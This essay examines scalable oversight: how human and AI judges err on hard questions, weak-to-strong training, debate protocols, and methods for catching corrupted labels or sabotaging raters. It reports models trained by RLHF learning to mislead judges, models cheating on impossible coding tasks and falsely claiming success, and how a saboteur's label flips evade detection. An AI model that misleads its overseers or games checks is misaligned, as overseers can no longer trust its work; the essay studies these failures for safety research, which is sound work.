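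A person and a model can get a high team score if the person copies the model's answers without checking them. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 55% accuracy. The model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, the team scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, but the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't already answer. On harder questions, where the person knows only 5% of the answers, the team scores 71.5%, barely better than the model alone.

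Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who consulted it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which didn't differ significantly from the model's score.

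The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated how likely each option was, read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

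The model was right on 75% of the problems. Participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted the model's answer. The research questions slightly but significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave of participants, but had no significant effect in the second wave or overall. Specialists later reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems the model got wrong, and thought only 39% of these research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

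Participants did their own research to check the model's answer, and afterwards they were more confident in it even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose more when the model was right, so they showed some discernment. Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, but some of it may be sensible reasoning by people who knew that the model was usually right and couldn't do a thorough search.

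Honest judgement can be much less accurate on the cases that matter than its average suggests. Suppose participants accepted 90% of the model's 36 right answers. To score 74% overall, they must have accepted about three quarters of its 12 wrong ones. Honest accuracy on those 12 questions would then be 26%, and the majority would be wrong even without corruption. More judges wouldn't help if they had all seen the same answer, because their errors would not be independent.

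These questions were hard to judge but not ambiguous, since they all had definite answers. Difficulty depended more on the question than on the person. In the main statistical model, the spread between questions was about three times the spread between participants. But the participants were not specialists, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts or stronger methods of oversight might do better.

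### How approval concentrates errors

Training can also concentrate judges' mistakes, because it removes the errors they catch. Suppose a model's outputs include 900 with obvious errors and 100 with hidden ones, and judges catch 95% of the obvious errors and 40% of the hidden ones. Suppose also that training acts as a filter that removes whatever the judges reject, and that it runs twice.

| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Share of errors that judges would catch |
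|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After one round | 45 | 60 | 64% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 36 | 43% |

The judges' accuracy on the remaining errors has dropped from 90% to 43%, even though the judges haven't become any worse. An estimate of honest accuracy made before training would therefore be too high for the trained model. The drop involved no attacker and didn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

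The filter also reduced the number of hidden errors from 100 to 36. Hidden errors become more common relative to sound outputs only if J is negative, which could happen if outputs with hidden errors look more complete than sound ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect with human judges in a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used human feedback methods to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The training made the models better at convincing judges but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The judges had only three to ten minutes per output, and more careful checking might have caught many of the errors.

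### The argument about automated safety research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and ask whether honest mistakes could still produce a convincing but false assessment that the next model is safe.

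Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Training on human approval would leave in place the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any human's, they add. For instance, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

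Judges may also share errors. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers have common blind spots. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. A safety assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if it states each paper's uncertainty correctly.

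Bowkis and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure how often it operates. They cite misbehavior by current models on very hard tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught those cases, so these results show that errors are common on hard tasks, not that reviewers miss them. The low agreement in *TASTE* is more direct evidence that reviewers struggle, though it concerns proposals rather than finished research.

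### When later tests correct the errors

People often correct their mistakes later, even when nobody could recognise them at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works in most fields. They argue that it works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and that alignment lacks the safe feedback that correction needs.

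Later tests can correct a wrong judgement only if the error has an observable consequence. A flawed prediction about an experiment has one, but a mistaken view of which problem matters most may not. The test must also be independent of the original mistake. If the same judges grade the outcome, or the test measures the same misleading proxy, the error can go unnoticed again. Finally, the result must arrive before the error does irreversible damage. The next experiment can correct a wrong forecast about a small research model, but if a wrong assessment leads to the release of a dangerous model, there may be no chance to try again.

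Some research judgements meet these conditions. Baig and colleagues point to studies that score research judgement by the results of later experiments instead of by agreement with other raters. Where experiments can settle which idea was better, a developer can train a judge on the results, so the judge doesn't have to learn the experts' mistakes. The 23% of disagreements in *TASTE* that came from different expectations about facts are natural candidates for this kind of training.

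Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports progress by AI agents on ten failures that researchers could measure, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked. It also notes that its evaluations only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that the team didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The agents' successes are therefore good evidence that iteration works when the target is measurable, but weaker evidence about errors in the choice of target, since repeated testing against a flawed measure would not reveal its flaw.

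Reliable tests don't have to cover every judgement. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, occasional checks by a perfect verifier were enough to counter some errors, but others needed far more frequent ones.

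## Do scalable oversight methods withstand errors on hard questions?

Scalable oversight methods try to get reliable supervision from imperfect judges, because nobody has a perfect verifier for tasks that honest judges can barely assess. Developers can train a strong model on a weaker judge's labels, hoping it won't repeat the judge's mistakes, or have two AI models debate in front of the judge. Both methods work despite scattered mistakes, but they can fail when mistakes cluster on recognisable kinds of hard question. Developers can also leave hard questions out of training, but then the model may not learn to answer them.

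### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might supervise a model more capable than themselves by putting a small language model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new cases. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for the student. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

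(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor's answers exactly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When students learned to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to human feedback, so the results on language tasks may be too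 optimistic.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter model supervising an eight-billion-parameter student. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Attempts to increase the gains mostly failed, including removing the labels that disagreed most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal features.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

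A student can beat its supervisor only by failing to copy some of its mistakes. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested which mistakes students copy. They started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate, choosing the labels in five different ways. They also included the weak model's own labels. The results chart covers three datasets and lists the six kinds of error in this order, apparently from the least recovery to the most:

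1. Flips on the longest prompts.
2. Flips on the shortest prompts.
3. Flips where a strong model trained on correct labels was most confidently right.
4. The weak model's own mistakes.
5. Flips where that strong model was least confident.
6. Flips at random.

The paper's text supports both ends of this order. Burns and colleagues describe random noise as an easy case for generalisation, and they found that students began to copy errors on long prompts much sooner than they copied a weak model's errors. A student can learn to reverse its answer whenever a prompt is long, but it cannot predict a random flip. As in the experiments on photographs and synthetic data, flips on cases that the strong model found difficult seem to have done less harm than flips on cases it found easy. Even a student that copied the errors on difficult cases would lose little, because the strong model was often wrong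 there anyway.

But those cases were hard for the strong model, whereas oversight deals with cases that are hard for the judge. A capable student may find many of these easy, so the judge's mistakes could be more like flipped labels on cases the student would have confidently gotten right.

A simpler experiment by Burns and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more cleanly. They took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained weak classifiers on only some of those features. A student with access to all the features could reproduce a weak classifier's answers exactly, and it scored hardly any better than that classifier. When the team replaced the weak labels with randomly corrupted ones of the same accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a classifier that used 300 features. The student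 was about as accurate as that classifier had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The most extreme test made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's answer and asked the student what it thought. The average fraction of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. On the original tasks, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels, had raised recovery to about 0.8. With the weak answer in the prompt, recovery with this term was only 0.046, and the results varied widely between tasks.

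A student therefore tends to copy the errors it can predict and averages out the rest. As with ordinary classifiers, the harm comes from recognisable kinds of cases where the supervisor's most likely answer is wrong.

More training can make a student copy more of its supervisor's errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found the same sequence in a mathematical model with easier and harder signals. When data were plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could then get worse with overtraining.

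### Are errors on hard cases predictable?

Hard cases are often recognisable. A model may detect that a proof is long, or that it contains a step reviewers tend to overlook, such as division by an unknown quantity. But detecting that judges struggle with a case isn't enough to predict which wrong answer they will give.

Suppose three judges grade proofs with a hidden division by zero. The first guesses, gets half the labels right, and teaches the student nothing about these proofs. The second is right 55% of the time, so with enough labels the student learns that the proofs are invalid. The third accepts any proof that reads smoothly, and the student learns to do the same. All three are bad at grading hard proofs, but only the third judge's errors are harmful, because the student can learn to predict them. Replacing a tenth of the second judge's labels with wrong ones would be enough to make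 that judge's errors harmful too.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student corrects its teacher's mistakes instead of copying them. In its theory, correction requires that each wrongly labelled case have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually give neighbours the same answer. If every mislabelled proof resembles three correctly labelled ones, a student that copies the mistake will probably get the three neighbours wrong too, so it disagrees with more labels than it matches. Correcting the mistake fits the labels better. If the neighbours all share the mistake, copying it does not worsen the student's fit to the labels.

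The student's representation of the cases determines which ones count as neighbours. In an example from the paper, the teacher calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that is given only a list of the words in each review can reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. If the student instead starts with features from a language model trained on sentences, it learns to recognise sentiment more generally and outperforms the rule.

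The teacher in this example always gives the same answer to the same text, so its error rate on any one text is either 0 or 100%. Lang and colleagues therefore consider the usual noise models a poor fit for weak teachers. Their objection also applies to AI judges that give fixed answers, and asking such a judge again won't reveal its mistake. Human panels do vary in their answers, but asking them again won't reveal a mistake that most members share.

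Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. They warn that this pattern may not hold when people supervise more capable models. Their students were unlikely to have learned how a small language model goes wrong, but a future model trained on human writing may predict human mistakes very well. The test with the weak answer in the prompt shows how bad the results could be if it does.

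### Proofs with obvious and hidden flaws

A student can learn about hard cases from labels that the judge got right for an easier reason. Suppose a proof both skips its main step and hides a division by zero. Judges reject it because of the skipped step. After many such proofs, a student able to spot the hidden division may learn to reject proofs that contain one, even when they have no obvious flaw.

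Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, built a theory in which each case can contain an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both, and the weak model sees only the easy one. Its labels are reliable wherever an easy pattern appears and very unreliable on cases with only a hard pattern. The stronger model trained on these labels therefore has to learn the hard pattern from cases that contain both.

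Shin and colleagues tested the theory on 19 text datasets, using an algorithm to estimate which cases overlapped. Students generally improved as the share of overlapping cases rose. A student could do worse than its weak supervisor when very few cases overlapped, and it came close to the ceiling when many did. In artificial data, where the researchers knew which patterns each case contained, most of the improvement was on cases with only the hard pattern.

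Overlapping cases could also make corruption much harder. Suppose there are 300 proofs whose only flaw is a hidden division by zero, and judges label 165 of them (55%) correctly. A saboteur could reverse the majority by flipping slightly more than 9% of the correct labels. Now suppose there are also 200 proofs with both a hidden division by zero and an obvious flaw, and judges label 190 of these correctly. If the student pools all 500 proofs, 71% of the labels are correct, and a saboteur who tampers only with the first 300 proofs would have to flip about 64% of their correct labels to reverse the majority.

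This protection lasts only while the student treats the hidden flaw the same way in both groups. A more flexible student could learn that judges reject a hidden division only when the proof also skips a step. It would then predict the judges' decisions more accurately but become worse at evaluating proofs.

### Which errors the student inherits

A supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it teaches. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved this for students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, such as a simple prediction rule fitted to a fixed set of features. The student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and training filters out the rest.

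In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Figures like these could arise if the student's limited features alone caused an error of 2, and the supervisor's error had a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. The student's error would be 2 + 1 = 3 if it filtered out the large part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its supervisor's, if it filtered out the small part.

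Li and Cai also simulated supervisors of varying quality. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai designed the structured case to show the effect and used only synthetic data, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about real judges.

More unlabelled data doesn't show which supervisor to use. Li and Cai describe two worlds with identical cases, supervisor labels and trained students, but different right answers. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Researchers can distinguish the two worlds only if they have some correct labels. In Li and Cai's theory, choosing how to weight the supervisors takes relatively few correct labels, because the number needed depends mainly on the number of supervisors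 rather than the number of features the student uses.

Random checks can still miss rare kinds of question. If one kind of hard question makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 correct labels has a 37% chance of including none of it. The danger grows if those questions are more common after training than during it. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier work by Yu and colleagues in which confidently wrong labels from a weak supervisor could completely destabilise a student after such a shift.

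### Training on easy cases only

If labels on hard cases are unreliable, a developer could discard them, train on easy cases and hope that the skill carries over. Burns and colleagues tested this on correctly labeled chess puzzles, each rated by how often people of different strengths solved it. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had without this training, or slightly worse.

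The training helped beyond the range it covered. Models generally improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but not on harder ones. On the language tasks, adding harder examples to the training data usually raised accuracy, though large models trained on easy examples often did well.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues measured the effect in more detail in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. In their formula, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β is σ(θ − β), where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained on one level at a time and tested on the other nine. Gains were largest on neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and on distant levels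 training sometimes left a model worse than before.

Other studies are more encouraging. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained models on 802 simpler planning problems. Every method they tried improved results on harder problems except plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning with GRPO worked best.

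Kordi and colleagues also used plain fine-tuning, so part of the disagreement may come from the training method. Part may also come from how difficulty is measured, since Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, question length and similar human measures had little relation to what models find hard. Oversight needs training to carry over to cases that people find hard to judge, and some of those may be easy for the model. The chess experiment used human ratings but tested playing, not judging. Kordi and colleagues also cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that reward models can carry over from easy to hard problems even when models trained to solve the problems don't.

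Leaving out hard cases protects a model from corrupted labels but gives up accuracy when the labels are right. Suppose a model trained only on easy proofs judges 70% of hard ones correctly. Training on the hard labels as well would raise this to 100% if most of them are right and lower it to 0% if corruption has made most of them wrong. Discarding the hard labels then gives higher average accuracy if the chance that most are wrong exceeds 30%. If the easy-only model were right just half the time, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

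### How debate narrows a dispute

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to make hard questions easier to judge instead of avoiding them. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human decides who wins. The hope is that each debater will point out the flaws in the other's case until the disagreement comes down to something simple enough for a person to check.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little the judge has to read. In one procedure, a debater, Alice, writes out a computation step by step, her opponent, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a proof with 1,000 steps, the judge makes one decision instead of 1,000, but the outcome depends entirely on that decision. If the flaw is a division by zero that 45% of judges overlook, an honest Bob can point to it and still lose 45% of the time. Bob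 can add an explanation, but debate works only if the explanation makes the flaw easier to see.

Experiments suggest that whether scalable oversight methods withstand errors on hard questions depends on why the judge finds those questions hard. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read. Debate could help by bringing out the relevant passages. Its advantage over a single AI adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

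The effect of debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise. People corrected their judgements through debate, but results with AI judges were mixed. In one version, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

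### A judge who errs on a small share of questions

Debate rules can also allow for the judge's remaining errors. Irving has suggested assuming that the human judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without assuming anyone knows which. The assumption covers systematic mistakes as well as careless ones.

Suppose Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Under the proposed rule, Bob may mark up to a share ε of all questions as ones on which he distrusts the judge. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob supplies the answer himself. If the judge is wrong on no more than that share, Bob can mark every question on which the judge's mistake would help Alice. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

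Nobody could write out Bob's marks for every possible question. One solution is to save a copy of Bob when the debate starts and ask it about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time so that its answers stay consistent. The organisers also test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The method requires Bob to think of many possible objections before the debate begins, which a debater of limited ability may be unable to do.

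### A small share of which questions?

A share of questions can only be measured relative to how common each question is. The natural distribution is the mix of questions people ordinarily meet. The induced distribution is the mix judges face after training has taught the debaters how to win.

Suppose a judge is right on 99% of ordinary questions and wrong on the other 1%, which all involve hidden divisions by zero. If the debaters steer half of their questions into that 1%, the judge is wrong half the time, even though it is still 99% accurate on ordinary questions. In general, if debate makes no question more than w times as common as before, an error rate of ε can rise to at most wε, and w is 50 in this example.

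Training rewards debaters for winning, so they have a reason to influence which questions reach the judge. A dishonest debater does best with a false step that judges usually accept. Even honest debaters tend to bring the judge hard questions, because they don't need to argue about obvious steps. Judges' errors on a rare kind of question can therefore decide a large share of debates.

The natural distribution also gives Bob too much power over specialised subjects. Suppose questions about some branch of mathematics make up 0.5% of ordinary questions, and ε is 1%. In a debate about that branch, Bob can mark every question in it, so Alice cannot establish even a true theorem. A rule that protects against the judge's errors could thus prevent the debate from settling many of the expert questions people wanted help with.

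Counting questions as they occur in actual debates removes this mismatch, and developers can observe that distribution by running the trained debaters. But the assumption then becomes much stronger, because the judge has to be right on nearly all of the questions that skilled debaters choose to contest. Further training can also change which questions they contest, so a measured error rate may soon be out of date.

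### Can anyone measure the share?

A serious objection is that many of these questions have no answer key, so nobody can count the judge's errors. One reply is to take a random sample of the judge's answers and pay for better ones to compare them with, for example by giving a team of specialists much more time. If the specialists find no mistakes in 300 of the judge's answers, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If debaters could make the questions the judge gets wrong 50 times as common, keeping the error rate in debates below 1% would require a rate below 0.02% on ordinary questions. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 15,000 answers without a mistake.

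This method measures only errors that the specialists can recognise. If they share the judge's blind spot, they will confirm the wrong answers. The method also needs a known distribution to sample from.

A second reply is to choose the allowance, ε, without measuring it. Developers could raise ε until debates stop producing useful results on some task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. This gives the most protection possible while keeping debates useful, but that may not be enough. If judges are wrong on 3% of questions and debates stop being useful when ε reaches 2%, developers will choose a value that is too low.

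### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Another approach is to reject arguments that depend too heavily on any one answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Alice divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob can either show that the result is too sensitive to small errors in those claims, in which case Alice loses, or choose one of them to debate further.

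In their example, Alice's claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. The table compares two ways she might defend it. If Alice is wrong, at least a certain number of her supporting papers must be false, and Bob looks for one by checking a paper at random.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False ones needed to overturn it | Bob's chance of finding one with a single check |
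|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | at least 2% |

The majority of 66 can withstand errors on about a sixth of the papers, but a single error can overturn the majority of 50. Honest verdicts of 55% were easy to reverse for the same reason. Li and colleagues let Bob object to the narrow majority, which forces Alice to find an argument that can withstand more errors.

Their measure of sensitivity, ρ, is about 4 for the larger majority, because one check has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If each claim rests on a further layer of papers, the chance of finding a lie after d layers is at least 1/ρ^d. With three layers, that is 1 in 64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would very probably expose a false claim. Checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 claims (99³). Li and colleagues proved that each debater's best strategy is honesty,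 whatever the other does, and that no protocol can need substantially fewer checks without assumptions about how human judgements are structured.

However, the proofs assume that the judge's final answers are correct. A wide majority gives some protection against wrong verdicts on a few papers, but if 17 papers rely on the same flawed method and the judge accepts it, the judge will be wrong about all of them. Repeating the debate also gives the judge more chances to reject something true. If one bad verdict is enough to defeat Alice, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random, an honest Alice has a 64% chance of losing at least one of 20 debates.

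*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human mistakes in its guarantees. It assumes limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly in each round, rather than an error rate over all questions. Repeating the checks then makes a false claim less and less likely to pass, unless the checks all miss the same flaw. These limits avoid the problem of choosing a distribution of questions only if they hold for every question the AI might raise, including those judges find hardest.

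## Can corruption on hard cases be detected or contained?

Corrupted labels on hard cases are difficult to find because honest judges also make many mistakes there. Developers can still limit the damage without finding every corrupted label. For example, they can cap each rater's share of the labels, have better judges check the trained model, and withhold an answer when the labels are nearly tied.

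### Catching a dishonest rater

Suppose a rater secretly reverses a random 10% of their answers. Their accuracy falls from 95% to 86% on easy cases, but only from 55% to 54% on hard ones, where almost half of the reversals correct an honest mistake.

Relative entropy measures how fast evidence against such a rater builds up. If honest raters are right with probability a and this rater is right with probability q, the relative entropy is

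D = q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

Each checked answer raises the log odds that the rater is dishonest by D, on average. D is 0.0586 on easy cases and 0.000202 on hard ones. Starting from even odds, the checker therefore needs about 79 easy answers to reach odds of 100 to 1, or about 22,800 hard ones, which is about 290 times as many. Even then, an honest rater who was slightly worse than average would look the same as a dishonest one.

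The danger is smaller than the factor of 290 suggests, because random reversals do little harm on hard cases. A saboteur who reverses only right answers does more harm but is easier to catch. If they reverse 10% of their answers this way, their accuracy falls to 85% on easy cases and 45% on hard ones. The checker then needs about 66 easy answers or 230 hard ones to catch them.

These numbers apply only if the checker knows the right answers, which is rare for hard cases. Developers can mix test questions with known answers into the ordinary work, but most known answers belong to easy cases, so a rater who cheats only on hard cases will pass. Developers can create hard test questions by planting a subtle flaw in a sound proof. An honest rater with 55% accuracy would miss six of these in a row less than 1% of the time, so a short test would expose someone who answers every hard case wrongly.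 Catching the more careful saboteur would still take about 230 questions, and raters might learn to recognise planted flaws.

Developers can also compare raters. Two independent raters with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The table shows how often various raters would agree with an honest one, and how many comparisons would give odds of 100 to 1 against the dishonest ones.

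| Rater | Agreement, easy cases | Agreement, hard cases | Comparisons needed, easy | Comparisons needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.5% | 50.5% | | |
| Reverses a random 10% | 82.4% | 50.4% | 150 | 2.3 million |
| Reverses 10%, all of them right answers | 81.5% | 49.5% | 120 | 23,000 |

On hard cases, honest raters agree barely more often than chance, so low agreement is almost no evidence of dishonesty. Judging raters by agreement can even cast suspicion on an accurate one. If most raters accept any proof that reads smoothly, the one who notices a division by zero will disagree with the others most often.

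### Filtering by loss

Other methods look for wrong labels instead of dishonest raters. The most common ones use the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that a network gives to the recorded label. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a high loss early in training suggests an error. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on low-loss examples picked by the other (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*). DivideMix splits the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, then treats the high-loss group as unlabelled.

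Suppose the network's probabilities match the share of each label among similar cases, as they roughly did in the experiments by Drory and colleagues. A right label then has a loss of 0.05 on an easy case and 0.60 on a hard one, while a wrong label has a loss of 3.00 on an easy case and 0.80 on a hard one. If the filter discards labels with a loss above 1, it removes the wrong labels on easy cases but keeps all the wrong labels on hard cases. If it discards labels with a loss above 0.5, it removes every label on the hard cases, right or wrong. A cut-off of 0.7 would work in theory, but a network's probabilities can easily vary enough between similar cases to hide the 0.2 difference in loss between right and wrong labels on hard cases.

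If corruption has reversed the majority, even a perfectly placed cut-off makes things worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 hard proofs, replacing 150 labels left about 468 right and 532 wrong. The right labels then have the higher loss, and a filter that removed them would leave only wrong labels on the hard proofs.

Correctly labelled examples commonly have a high loss. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) examined a food-recognition dataset with instance-dependent noise at a nominal rate of 50%. About 11% of the correctly labelled examples had a loss above the dataset's median, so keeping only the half with the lowest loss would have discarded them. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) describes the same problem with EL2N, a score for how far a network's prediction is from the recorded label. Ambiguous examples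 with correct labels can score as high as mislabelled ones, so a simple threshold may remove both.

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, try to avoid this by sorting examples into three groups. Their method gives each example a trust value, which falls when the loss on the recorded label exceeds the entropy (uncertainty) of the network's prediction. It corrects only the lowest-trust group and leaves the ambiguous middle group alone. In early trials with just two groups, it changed many correct labels on borderline cases.

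Under Moturu and colleagues' formula, the downward push on a wrong label's trust value is about 25 times weaker when the network gives the right answer a probability of 55% rather than 95%. Wrong labels on hard cases will therefore tend to stay in the middle group, where the method doesn't correct them. In one test with 20% uniform noise, the trust values ranked a wrong label below a correct one 98% of the time. But they tested only uniform noise, so this result doesn't show how well the method works when errors fall on hard cases.

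### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a network's predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong, then removes that many. Pickler and colleagues describe several versions. The one called pruning by class has four steps:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a network trained on the others.
2. For each class, average the probability that the network gives to that class on examples labelled as belonging to it. This average becomes the class's threshold.
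3. Count the examples that carry one label but exceed the threshold of another class, and use the counts to estimate the number of wrong labels in each class.
4. Remove that many examples from each class, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability.

In the earlier dataset of 10,000 ratings, before any corruption, 450 of the 9,000 easy proofs and 450 of the 1,000 hard ones have wrong labels. If half of the easy proofs are valid and the network's probabilities again match the label shares, both thresholds are about 86 to 87%. When an easy proof has a wrong label, the network gives the correct class a probability of 95%, which is above that class's threshold. For a hard proof, neither class gets a probability above 55%, so mislabeled hard proofs never reach a threshold.

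The method therefore estimates about 500 wrong labels when there are 900. It removes about 250 labels from each class. These are all 450 errors on the easy proofs and about 50 labels on the hard ones. About 22 of those 50 are wrong "valid" labels, to which the network gives a probability of 45%. The other 28 or so are correct "invalid" labels, which the method removes because their probability of 55% is the next lowest in their class. After a saboteur replaces 150 labels on the hard proofs, the number of wrong labels rises to about 980, but the estimate stays at 500.

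Confident learning leaves most correct labels on hard proofs in place, but it is relatively slow. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that it needed four extra training runs, or about 23 minutes of GPU time, to check 5,000 images. The paper's own audit used only the final model and took 14 seconds. The audit also separated right from wrong labels better when the noise favoured particular wrong classes, but that comparison did not test errors on hard cases.

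### How well filters work in tests

Pickler and colleagues compared detection methods by letting each one flag as many labels as were actually wrong. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each method missed. The last column shows results for their most consistent method, which averages the network's predictions over all of training and measures how far the recorded label scores below the highest-scoring other label.

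| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Final loss | Confident learning | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise, 20% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 40% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three human labels, 9% | 34% | 37% | 23% |
| Clothing1M, web labels, 38% | 32% | 38% | 28% |
| Food-101N, web labels, 19% | 44% | 45% | 35% |

Every method missed more human and web errors than uniform ones. On CIFAR-10, the errors that remained after a majority vote were the hardest to find. One likely reason is that voting removes careless slips but keeps mistakes that two of the three workers shared. Voting also lowers the error rate, and rare errors are harder to find, which may explain part of the difference.

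Another kind of detector estimates how much each example influences the model's fit to that same example. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) found that this works well for uniform noise above 10%, but didn't study noise that depends on the individual case.

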